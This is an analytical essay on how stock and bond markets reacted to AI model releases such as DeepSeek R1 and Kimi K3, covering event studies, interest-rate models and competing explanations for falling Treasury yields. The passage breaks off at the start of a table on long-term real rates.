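Taboga (2026) compared the two Chinese launches, R1 and K3, in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Both models came close to the best American ones, and both labs offered or promised open weights. The table gives price changes from the close on 24 January 2025 to the close on 27 January for R1, and from 15 to 17 July 2026 for K3. The R1 figures cover only one trading day because the period included a weekend, while the K3 figures cover two.

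| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |

Taboga warns that these returns are unadjusted and that companies were reporting earnings in both windows. The July window also included a wider fall in chip shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Other news could have enlarged the falls or hidden part of them, so Taboga does not treat the figures as even an upper limit on the models' effect.

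Nvidia's 17% fall after R1 was too large for daily noise to explain. Assuming a beta of 2, the S&P 500's 1.5% fall would account for 3 percentage points, which leaves an abnormal return of −14%, more than five times the daily noise of 2.5%. Even this calculation probably attributes too much of Nvidia's fall to the market, because most of the index's fall was Nvidia's own. The S&P 500 companies were worth roughly $50 trillion, so Nvidia's $590 billion loss made up about 1.2 points of the 1.5% fall. The other companies together lost only about 0.3%.

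The same calculation for K3 gives Nvidia an abnormal return of −1.6% over two days. Noise alone would typically move the shares by 3.5% in that time, so the return is not evidence that K3 mattered to chipmakers.

A 1.5% fall is unremarkable for the S&P 500. A researcher who looked only at the index would have classified both reactions as muted, even though Nvidia lost more value on one of those days than any company had ever lost in a single day.

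### The same ability at a much lower price

R1's abilities were not new. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific problems, and o1's scores had been public since September 2024. On the day OpenAI published them, the Nasdaq beat the S&P 500 by only a quarter of a percentage point. If reaching that level of ability were enough to move Nvidia's share price by 17%, the price should have moved much more than it did in September.

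DeepSeek's low prices were new. It charged developers $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, 27 times as much. DeepSeek also estimated that the main training run for R1's underlying model had cost about $5.6 million. Taboga compares this with outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that better AI would require buying ever more chips. If a lab could get the same result with far fewer, Nvidia's future sales looked smaller.

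The $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and failed experiments, and later analyses questioned DeepSeek's claims about its costs. But share prices respond to what investors believe at the time, and the falls fit a belief that AI would need less computing. Chipmakers' shares fell most. Meta, which buys huge numbers of chips and gives away its own models, rose 1.9%, and Amazon gained 0.2%. But Microsoft and Alphabet, which are also large buyers, fell by 2.1% and 4.2%, so investors did not simply move money from companies that sell chips to companies that buy them.

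R1 was also an open model from a Chinese lab that American export controls were supposed to hold back. From this one event, we can't separate the effects of its low price and of a new competitor. K3 is a useful comparison because it was also an open Chinese model but wasn't cheap.

### A new competitor at the usual price

At its release, K3 ranked third on a composite of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Running all the tests with K3 cost 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but 3.4 times as much as with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared.

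Press reports at the time still treated K3 as a second R1. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal linked that week's fall of about 10% in chip shares to fears that cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for expensive processors. In Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (2026), an analyst named Weinbach disagreed, saying K3 is so large that running it well takes Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million per rack.

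The timing also counts against the Journal's explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that chip shares were already selling off when K3 came out. If the Journal's 10% refers to the Philadelphia index, chip shares had lost more than 4% that week before the close on 15 July, the day before the launch.

Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax had better reason to fall. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 overtook it, and MiniMax sold a model in a related market. Goldman Sachs, cited in The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*, attributed the falls to worries about prices and about how long any Chinese lab could stay in the lead. Zhipu was losing its position to a better product that cost about two and a half times as much per token as GLM-5.2.

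Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open models, yet Alibaba lost only 0.7% and Tencent 1.3%, while Xiaomi gained 3.9%. Taboga argues that their customers, distribution and cloud services protect them when a competitor gives away a strong model. The simpler explanation that AI models are only a small part of what these companies sell fits just as well.

Zhipu's 35.1% fall also needs a larger allowance for noise than Nvidia's 17.0%, because few Zhipu shares were available to trade and their price was already swinging widely. FT中文网's *From scarcity to execution* put the number of freely tradable shares at about 11.7 million before 8 July 2026, when early investors became free to sell another 25.7 million. The Standard reported a gain of as much as 40% on 22 June. If Zhipu's daily noise was 8%, a two-day fall of 35% is about three times the typical two-day movement, which is unusual but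 much less so than Nvidia's fall after R1.

Investors have also rewarded Zhipu for its own advances. CNBC reported that its shares rose 30% in February 2026 after it released GLM-5, which Zhipu said came close to Claude Opus 4.5 in coding, and that MiniMax rose 11% after its own launch. Chinese leaders' calls for wider use of AI at about the same time may have contributed to the gains. Both labs' shares fell sharply again in late October when Moonshot presented K3.1 Pro, according to IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026).

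These cases support the idea that the labs' private ownership helped to hide reactions to GPT-4, o1 and o3. They also suggest that a lab's shares respond most to news that changes its position relative to competitors.

### Software shares in February 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic launched plug-ins for legal, sales, marketing and data work in Claude Cowork, an agent that writes documents and organises files. Share prices fell hardest on the following Tuesday. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) listed falls of 19.7% for LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online; 14% for RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis; and 10.5% for the financial-data company FactSet. Thomson Reuters, which owns both the news agency and the competing legal database Westlaw, fell by more than 15%. The S&P 500 lost 0.84%, a normal day's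 movement.

Shares in some of these companies had been falling for months. Thomson Reuters lost about 22% in 2025, and RELX had nearly halved since February 2025. Investors already feared that AI would compete with these companies' products, and the plug-ins were a concrete example of that competition. Publicis, the French advertising group, published its results on the same Tuesday, so its fall of more than 9% may have had little to do with Anthropic.

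Security companies' shares fell next, after Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in software, on Friday 20 February. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* reports that JFrog, which helps companies manage the software they build, dropped nearly 25% that day. CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler each lost around 11% the following Monday.

IBM's shares fell 13.2% on that same Monday, 23 February, their largest daily loss since October 2000, according to Daily Sabah's *IBM shares slump most since 2000 amid Anthropic AI tool shock*. Anthropic had published a blog post about using Claude Code to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks, insurers and governments still use on IBM mainframes. AI's ability to do this work was hardly news. IBM had long sold AI tools for the same job, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, and Anthropic had held a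 webinar on modernising banks' old systems in August 2025.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* studies the COBOL episode with an event calendar. The calendar includes an Anthropic webinar on 27 January, the press coverage on 23 and 24 February, and an Anthropic report on jobs on 5 March, but not the legal plug-ins. The sample has eight companies that maintain or modernise old systems, including IBM and Accenture, and sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems. The paper uses seven large software companies as the benchmark instead of the whole market.

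From 23 to 25 February, the eight service companies had an average abnormal return of −6.4%, with a standard error of 1.4%. IBM explains only part of the fall. If its abnormal return was close to −13%, the other seven still averaged about −5%. Nearly all of the loss came on the 23rd. If the window had started a day later, on the study's nominal event date, the average fall would have been only 0.9%.

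Cheaper COBOL modernisation should save banks, insurers and payment companies money, yet their average abnormal return was −2.6%, which the obvious interpretation doesn't explain. Either investors sold anything they associated with old software, or other news that Monday hurt financial companies. The standard errors also don't account for related companies' shares moving together, and the study presents both results as exploratory.

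### Capability compared with costs, competitors and products

| News | What was new | Who moved | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Better mathematics and programming | No separate reaction visible | – |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Ability like o1's at about 1/27 of the price | Chipmakers fell | After a week |
| Cowork plug-ins, January 2026 | An agent fitted to legal and data work | Legal and data companies fell | Second trading day |
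| Claude Code Security, February 2026 | A tool that finds software flaws | Security companies fell | Same and next trading day |
| COBOL post, February 2026 | A proposed use for an existing tool | IBM and similar companies fell | Same day |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | A strong competitor at a high price | Zhipu and MiniMax fell | Within two trading days |

In every case that moved prices, investors could name the companies that stood to lose. The gains o1-preview made in mathematics might eventually matter to thousands of businesses, but nobody could say which ones, by how much or when. News about a product or a price lets investors work out whose revenue is at risk, even when the technical advance behind it is less impressive.

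All five share price moves were falls, even though investors were generally enthusiastic about AI. A cheaper legal assistant mostly benefits the companies that use it, but each saves only a tiny amount, while the losses are concentrated in a few specialised sellers. The gains and losses may largely cancel out in an index.

The last five rows of the table were included because share prices moved and reporters blamed AI, which is a serious weakness. Similar news has also passed without much effect. DeepSeek published its $5.6 million estimate on 27 December 2024, a month before Nvidia's record loss, and Nvidia fell 2% that day in a declining market. The reaction in late January came only after DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. The delay may mean that investors weren't paying attention. A fair test would list price cuts, new competitors and product launches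 in advance, then measure the reaction to all of them.

### Whether investors overreacted

Many of these falls later reversed. Nvidia's 17% fall erased $590 billion, so the company had been worth about $3.5 trillion. It passed $5 trillion in October 2025, more than 40% above its value before the fall. Its quarterly revenue nearly doubled in the year to April 2026, from $44 billion to $82 billion.

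Cheaper models seem to have increased the demand for computing. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.5 trillion tokens when DeepSeek released R1 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises when it becomes cheaper to use. Investors who sold Nvidia because they expected chip sales to shrink were wrong.

A recovery doesn't prove that the original fall was a mistake. American technology shares rose again after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced new investments worth many billions of dollars, which investors could not have known about in January. The best argument that they overreacted is that they already knew the cost figures came from DeepSeek itself and covered only part of the work.

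The S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26% between late January 2026 and its low in April, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). By 6 October it was up 5% for the year, after analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% to 20.6%. Several analysts told Jose that fears of AI disruption had exceeded what the evidence supported.

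The recovery was slower than one would expect after a day of panic. Zahn (2026) reported in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* that most of the companies that fell on 3 February regained part of their losses the next day. The index, however, kept falling for two months and began to recover only in late June. By then investors had seen new earnings and new partnerships. Anthropic had announced on 24 February that Cowork would connect to LegalZoom's and Salesforce's products, and the chief executive of Thomson Reuters spoke at the event, according to the Law Gazette.

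Individual companies have gone in opposite directions since. Herbert (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article in Arabic translation, gives their returns for 2026 up to late November:

- Palo Alto Networks: +89%
- CrowdStrike: +72%
- Salesforce and Adobe: down more than 30% each
- Intuit: −58%

Investors initially misjudged whether AI would help or hurt security companies. They sold CrowdStrike in February because AI could find software flaws, then bought it back because attackers could use AI too and customers would need more protection. Investors are still worried about Intuit, Adobe and Salesforce. The sell-off looks mostly like an overreaction for the software index as a whole, but not for every company in it.

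By late November the software index was again slightly down for the year, and so were the S&P 500's chipmakers, the favourites until autumn. The Nasdaq 100 had fallen 20% from its October record. Bloomberg, as relayed in 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), blamed election victories by opponents of new data centres and heavy AI spending, which had turned cash flow negative at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. This news, too, was about the money going into and coming out of AI rather than what the models could do. Kristina Hooper, a strategist at the investment firm Man Group, told Herbert that investors don't know who AI's eventual winners and losers will be.

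### Long-term profits and transformative AI

The largest of these falls do involve judgements about the distant future. Suppose investors discount a company's payments to shareholders at 8% a year and expect them to grow by 4%. The first ten years of payments then make up only 31% of the share price, so a few bad years would not be enough to cause a 20% fall like LegalZoom's. Investors would have to write off either almost two-thirds of those payments or about 29% of all later ones. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the investment firm Schroders, similarly told Reuters in February that rapid progress in AI made long-term valuations harder to defend.

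But these price changes don't show whether investors expect transformative AI. An investor who thinks AI will matter about as much as the internet did and one who expects AGI by 2030 would both sell LegalZoom shares because they doubt people will still pay the company in 2036. Both would also sell Zhipu when it loses its lead.

R1 comes closer to separating them. If reasoning models had become far cheaper to build, AGI was arguably closer, and investors who expected AGI to bring shareholders large profits should have bid up companies in general. Excluding Nvidia, the S&P 500 fell about 0.3% that day. With daily noise of 1%, this rules out a gain from R1 of more than about 1.7%. Investors may have raised their estimate of AGI's probability slightly, or not thought about AGI at all.

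## Higher profits offset by higher interest rates

Share prices could stay flat after good AI news even if investors believe it and expect listed companies to profit. Faster growth means larger future dividends, but people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. Interest rates then rise, so investors discount those dividends more heavily.

### When growth and interest rates cancel out

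If a share's dividends grow at a constant rate g forever and investors discount them at a rate r, its price as a multiple of next year's dividend is

price/dividend = 1/(r − g)

In a standard economic model, the discount rate itself depends on growth:

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ is impatience, the extra return people demand just for waiting a year. γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Someone who becomes twice as rich values another dollar half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. With γ at 2, an investor who expects to be 2% richer next year values a dollar received then about 4% less than a dollar today. If impatience adds another 2%, the investor will lend only at 6% or more.

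Putting the second equation into the first gives

price/dividend = 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

The table shows what happens when expected growth doubles from 2% to 4% and ρ is 2%.

| Case | Discount rate | Price/dividend at 2% growth | Price/dividend at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | rises from 4% to 6% | 50 | 50 |
| γ = 2 | rises from 6% to 10% | 25 | 16.7 |
| γ = 1, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction | rises from 5% to 7% | 33.3 | 33.3 |

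When γ is 1, the discount rate rises as much as growth does, so share prices don't change. When γ is 2, the discount rate rises twice as much as growth, and share prices fall by a third even though dividends will grow twice as fast. Share prices rise only if γ is below 1. At 0.75, for example, the price-dividend ratio would rise from 67 to 100.

A yearly risk of extinction works like extra impatience, because a payment is worthless if nobody is alive to spend it. A 1% risk raises ρ from 2% to 3% and lowers the ratio in the first case from 50 to 33. News that made both fast growth and extinction more likely could therefore lower share prices, even if investors were certain that companies would profit for as long as people survived.

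These results depend on strong assumptions: that growth changes immediately and permanently, that dividends grow at the same rate as everyone's consumption, and that investors demand no extra return for risk. The formula also treats all investors as one person who consumes the whole economy's output. Delaying the change weakens the effect. If γ is 2 and faster growth starts in ten years, the ratio falls from 25 to about 19 instead of 16.7.

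The assumption about dividends matters more. If AI let companies keep a growing share of national income, dividends might grow by 4.5% a year while consumption grew by 4%. With γ at 1, the ratio would then rise from 50 to 67. Dividends can't outgrow consumption forever, but they could do so for long enough to matter to investors.

This explanation can be tested because it requires real interest rates to rise on good AI news. Suppose a release raises expected growth by 0.1 percentage points. If γ is 1, shares stay flat and real rates rise by 10 basis points, while if γ is 2, shares fall by 2.4% and real rates rise by 20 basis points. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) also predicted that the prospect of transformative AI would raise real rates, whether people expected fast growth or extinction, because they would save less in either case.

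Evidence for the link between growth and interest rates is mixed. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Chow and colleagues found higher medium-term real rates in countries with higher expected growth, but earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or negative relationship.

### Bond yields fell around AI releases

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures, so its price rises when its yield falls. Since a government bond's payments are fixed, changes in its yield mostly reflect changes in the discount rate. Yields on inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) are also mostly unaffected by changes in inflation forecasts.

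In Andrews and Farboodi's study of 30 model releases, long-term yields fell on both ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS, whereas this explanation requires them to rise. The average fall exceeded ten basis points at some maturities and lasted at least six weeks. A fall of ten basis points adds about 1% to the price of a ten-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, and about 3% to the price of a thirty-year one.

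The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. The next table shows how often changes at least as large would occur if releases had no effect on yields. One test compares the releases with random dates, and the other shifts the yield data in time. All figures are corrected for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases | Random dates, 15-day window | Random dates, 30-day window | Shifted data, 15-day window | Shifted data, 30-day window |
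|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| AGI forecast moved earlier | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| AGI forecast moved later | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The windows extend 15 or 30 trading days on either side of a release. Results are weaker for the longer window, which is consistent with a brief reaction. Choosing the shorter window for its better results would overstate the evidence. Andrews and Farboodi point out that doubling the smaller p-value for each test corrects for having tried both windows. For releases that brought the forecast forward, the corrected p-values are 1.4% with random dates and 6% with shifted data.

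A significant result in one group and an insignificant result in another don't prove that the groups differ. The rank correlation between changes in yields and changes in forecasts is better evidence because it uses all 30 releases. In the 15-day window, correlations that strong would arise by chance only 0.3% of the time after correction, but the 30-day window shows no significant relationship.

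Andrews and Farboodi also estimated the effects separately for releases up to the end of 2023, in 2024 and in 2025. In all three periods, yields fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, but each period had only three to nine such releases, so the individual estimates are imprecise.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) checked the result with a different measure. They used four models to estimate the average short-term real interest rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, removing the extra returns investors demand for holding long-term bonds. They then added up the changes in each estimate over three-day windows around 26 releases, taken from Andrews and Farboodi's list with one date corrected. The estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, depending on which of the four models was used.

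That is about one basis point per release, much less than the fall in long-term yields. The shorter windows miss any movement in the weeks before a release, and the models leave out part of what determines a bond's yield. But the change is again downward, whereas the offset requires expected real rates to rise.

### The 2025 and 2026 versions

Andrews and Farboodi first published the bond study in *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). It covered 17 release dates in 2023 and 2024 from five labs, including DeepSeek, which releases its models openly. Yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. They read this as a sign that investors had become more pessimistic about growth, less worried about extreme outcomes, or both.

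They had expected that if investors learned a lot from releases, yields would move more than usual, sometimes up and sometimes down. Instead, yields moved no more than usual, but they tended to fall. This makes the result harder to dismiss as the product of a few turbulent weeks, but it also means individual releases rarely stand out.

In September 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen posted the abstract of a new version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He answered "No" to the question in the paper's title, whether markets believe in transformative AI. His summary goes further than the evidence. If investors had ruled out transformative AI and learned nothing about it from the model releases, government bond yields would have had no reason to move around those releases. Investors who lower their estimate of the probability of transformative AI must also have started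 with an estimate above zero.

The July 2026 version dropped DeepSeek, added ChatGPT's release and the 2025 releases, and used a regression to deal with overlapping windows. It also reports results separately for releases that brought AGI forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. These results make the pessimistic interpretation less natural, because it would require investors to lower their growth forecasts mainly when AI was progressing faster than forecasters had expected. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that what falling yields imply about growth depends on the economic model.

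### Lower growth or less fear of extreme outcomes

In the simplest model, yields fall because investors expect slower growth, see less chance of an extreme outcome, or are less certain about growth. Andrews and Farboodi separated these possibilities with an extended version of the earlier equation for the discount rate:

long-term rate ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²nσ²

Here δ is the yearly probability of an event after which investments no longer matter, such as extinction or abundance so great that nobody needs to save. σ² measures uncertainty about long-run growth, and n is the number of years AI has already affected growth.

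Greater uncertainty about the whole economy's growth would lower rates for 20 years ahead more than rates for 11 years ahead, because small differences in the growth rate compound. A change in expected growth or in δ would lower both equally. In the TIPS data, rates for years 11 to 20 fell almost evenly. The part of the fall common to all those years was 0.098 percentage points, larger than in nearly 99% of the placebo samples, while the difference between nearer and later years was unremarkable. Greater uncertainty therefore probably isn't the cause.

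If γ is 2, the average release must have lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points, which are implausibly large changes. Expected growth would have fallen by most of a normal 2% rate during three years of rapid AI progress. Alternatively, investors would have had to believe in 2022 that the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance was at least 2.9%, then abandon that belief as AI improved.

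Less fear of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. If extinction became less likely, an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected bond maturing on the same day should gain the same percentage, because neither would be of any use after extinction. But Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary bonds gained more at maturities of nine years or longer, and the difference was at least marginally significant. Investors may therefore also have lowered their forecasts of inflation in the distant future.

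Slower growth is compatible with higher profits for AI companies. As the 2025 version noted, a company can earn a lot by replacing workers at a slightly lower cost, without making the economy grow much faster. That could help explain why shares in companies exposed to AI beat others around model releases while the index barely moved.

Bond prices can also rise because investors fear a disaster they would survive. Andrews and Farboodi distinguish such a disaster from extinction because a safe payment is especially valuable to someone who has lost a job or most of their savings. On this view, good news about AI capabilities could lower yields even if it raised expected growth, provided it also made a severe but survivable crisis more likely.

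### Gains that bond buyers don't share

The simple model treats all investors as one person, but the people who buy government bonds may gain little from AI. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model around such differences between investors, and the abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his baseline case, AI that automates most human work raises yearly growth from 2% to 11%, while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero.

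In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI makes owners of shares and other risky assets richer. Other people may earn less from their work and expect to consume less, even though the economy is growing quickly. If their demand determines bond prices, they will save more and accept lower yields.

PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* suggests a similar motive, with workers saving more because they fear for their jobs. Andrews and Farboodi found no evidence of greater uncertainty, but that doesn't contradict this explanation because their calculation concerns total consumption. A worker's own future can become much less certain while the growth forecast for the whole economy stays the same.

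Maresca's result depends on the choice of model. His earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), predicted higher interest rates before transformative AI arrives. His new model also predicts only a small effect on yields at all maturities, which is hard to reconcile with repeated falls of around ten basis points per release.

The share data also offer little evidence that strong model releases make shareholders richer. If they did, share prices should rise around the releases, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia moved roughly as they did around random dates. Any gains could have gone to owners of private labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or been too small to detect in the index.

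### A glut of savings

Rich people save a larger share of their income than others do. If AI increases their wealth, they may put some of their additional savings into government bonds. This could lower interest rates even if nobody expected to become poorer.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models this with capital owners who value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. In the long run, the interest rate is

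r = ρ/(1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their desire to hold it. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If their wealth then grows by 20%, θW rises to 1.2 and the rate falls to about 1.8%.

But the July 2026 version predicts higher rates first. In the model, investors overestimate the returns on AI, companies rush to build data centres and other capital, and their demand for money pushes interest rates up. Rates end up lower only if the boom lasts long enough to leave the economy with much more capital. If investors lose their optimism too soon, the economy returns to where it started.

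So good AI news should raise yields on short-term bonds, which mature during the boom, and lower yields only on bonds that mature well after it. But around the releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities. An earlier version of Caballero's paper, which Andrews and Farboodi cite, emphasized the link between owners' wealth and saving more, and fits the data better. Like Maresca's model, though, it works only if AI news makes capital owners richer, and the broad index shows no sign of that.

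Officials at the Federal Reserve, which sets short-term US interest rates, also disagree about how AI will affect rates. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise them because companies will invest more and households will save less. Chair Kevin Warsh thinks AI will lower inflation by making production cheaper, which would allow lower rates.

Short-term real yields could have fallen because investors expected lower rates for Warsh's reason, but then their short-term inflation forecasts should have fallen too. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, the inflation rates implied by bond prices rose slightly, though not significantly, at short maturities around releases that brought AGI forecasts forward. They fell only at longer maturities.

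### Safer government finances

US government bonds aren't perfectly safe. If AI makes the economy grow faster, the government will collect more tax and have less trouble repaying its debt. Investors might then accept a lower yield on its bonds even if the interest rate on a truly risk-free loan stayed the same or rose.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate this effect from the Congressional Budget Office's budget forecasts. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, tax revenue falls by $572 billion, but mandatory spending on programmes such as Social Security falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth improves the government's finances for the same reason, and they calculate that an extra 0.1 points of yearly growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower nominal yields by about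 70 basis points.

In the windows they studied, ten-year yields fell by 6.6 basis points over three days and 9 basis points over fifteen. On their estimate, a release would have to raise expected growth by only about 0.013 percentage points to cause a fall of 9 basis points. That is far more believable than the 0.049-point fall in expected growth that the simple model implies, and it is in the direction one would expect from good news.

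A direct measure of default risk doesn't support this explanation. Investors can buy credit default swaps, which pay out if the US government fails to repay its debt. If its finances had become safer, this insurance should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on five-year bonds fell, but the price of five-year insurance mostly followed its placebo average, apart from a brief move early in the window.

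Default insurance doesn't cover every way bondholders can lose money. A government that borrows in its own currency can let inflation reduce the real value of its debt instead of missing a payment. Kung and colleagues expect part of the fall in yields to come from lower inflation forecasts, but those can't explain why TIPS yields fell, because TIPS already compensate their owners for inflation.

They also expect a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for making one long loan instead of a series of short ones. PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to the term premium. This estimate, from a Federal Reserve staff model, fits the fiscal explanation, but a greater desire for safe savings could also lower the term premium.

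Investors' reactions to budget news suggest that the fiscal effect is too small. Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig (2025) found in *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?* that ten-year yields rise by the equivalent of 6.75 basis points when the government's deficit increases persistently by 1% of GDP. At that rate, a fall of 9 basis points would require each release to improve the yearly budget balance by about 1.3% of GDP. Seventeen releases would together improve it by nearly 23% of GDP, several times the deficit.

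Christensen and Rudebusch reached a similar conclusion about the size of fiscal effects. They examined 52 budget events between 2020 and 2025, most of which pointed to larger deficits. Averaged across the four estimates, the long-run real rate rose by only 18 basis points in total around these events, during one of the largest expansions of projected US debt in modern times. But their measure excludes the term premium, where much of the fiscal effect could appear.

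AI might not improve the government's finances much in any case. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, lists several ways in which it could do the opposite:

- People could live longer and collect more in pensions and health care.
- Displaced workers could need income support.
- Income could shift from wages to capital, lowering the average tax rate.
- Higher interest rates could make the debt more expensive.
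- An AI arms race could increase defence spending.

This explanation is hard to combine with Maresca's or Caballero's. In their models, yields fall because AI's gains go mainly to capital owners, and this shift from wages to capital would also reduce the extra tax the government collects.

### Open models moved yields the other way

Björkegren found that the change in interest rates around a model's release seems to depend on whether the lab lets people download the model, which it shouldn't if faster AI progress lowers interest rates in general. The table gives the changes in thirty-year yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it.

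| Bond | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| TIPS | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

The ranges come from different estimates. Across all 47 releases, Björkegren found an average change close to zero. The fall in Treasury yields after closed releases is highly significant, while the rise after open ones is less certain and sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend. The most reliable finding is the difference between open and closed releases. This difference is smaller for TIPS because inflation forecasts also rose around open releases and fell around closed ones.

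The result doesn't seem to be due to open models' tendency to lag behind the best closed ones, or to the fact that many come from Chinese labs. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how yields reacted to stronger and weaker models, or to Chinese open models and others. Forecasts of AGI also changed by similar amounts around open and closed releases.

He also did not find that yields fell more around releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, which appears to contradict Andrews and Farboodi's result. The different samples may explain this. If open and closed models have opposite effects, mixing them could hide a relationship within each group. His estimates for closed models alone show larger falls when forecasts moved forward, but they are very imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the releases that brought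 forecasts forward, though the result was less statistically significant.

Explanations based on who receives the gains fit the difference between open and closed models better than the fiscal explanation does, because faster growth should raise tax revenue whichever kind of model causes it. A closed model may mainly enrich its owners, who save much of what they earn. An open model lets many companies build their own products, and they may borrow to do so, which would push yields up. Björkegren suggests both possibilities but doesn't test them.

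### Quiet shares and moving bonds

Higher interest rates don't explain why share indices barely moved around these releases, because rates fell. They fell most around the releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, when the offset should have been strongest. The simple version of the explanation therefore fails for the closed models that most studies of muted reactions examine.

Falling yields also make the lack of a share-price reaction slightly more puzzling, because the change that lifted bond prices should have lifted share prices too. If r − g is 4%, lowering the discount rate by ten basis points without changing expected dividends raises share prices by about 2.6%. The tests on the S&P 500 could easily have missed a gain of that size, so the index may have risen a little. Alternatively, investors may have lowered their profit forecasts or demanded more compensation for risk.

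Real interest rates rose over the whole period, even though they fell around model releases. If investors gradually raised their growth forecasts between releases, higher rates might have held back share prices over months or years. That would help explain the level of the market, but not why it barely moved when a particular model was released.

The idea that higher interest rates offset higher profits fits open model releases better than closed ones. Yields rose around open releases, and in 2023 and 2024 share prices did worse around them than around closed releases, though that difference was not reliable.

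A higher risk premium could also hold back share prices. This premium is the extra return that investors demand for owning shares instead of safe bonds. In Maresca's model, it rises from 6% to more than 20%, so investors discount dividends much more heavily even though the safe interest rate is close to zero. Government bond yields can't rule this out. Corporate bonds provide a rough check, because investors who become more worried about risk usually also demand more compensation for lending to companies. Around the 17 releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, the gap between corporate and government yields narrowed slightly.

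## Investors who doubt, overlook or cannot trade on transformative AI

Share prices would also barely move at a launch if the market gave little weight to the possibility that AI will transform the economy. Investors might have thought about transformative AI and judged it unlikely, in which case the steady prices reflect a considered forecast. Or they might never have connected a benchmark score with economic growth, so that prices contain no forecast of its effects. Some investors might also believe in transformative AI but have no trade worth making, which would leave prices reflecting only what everyone else thinks.

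### What long-term interest rates imply

The best-known argument that investors don't expect transformative AI soon comes from a January 2023 essay by Chow and colleagues. They looked at bonds instead of shares because the prospect of either explosive growth or extinction should discourage saving, which would raise real interest rates.

In the essay's model, the economy normally grows by 1.8% a year. Each year there is some chance of transformative AI, after which either growth jumps to 30% (85% probability) or humanity dies out (15%). The table shows how much different forecasts should raise the 30-year real interest rate, compared with a world in which transformative AI is impossible.

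| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
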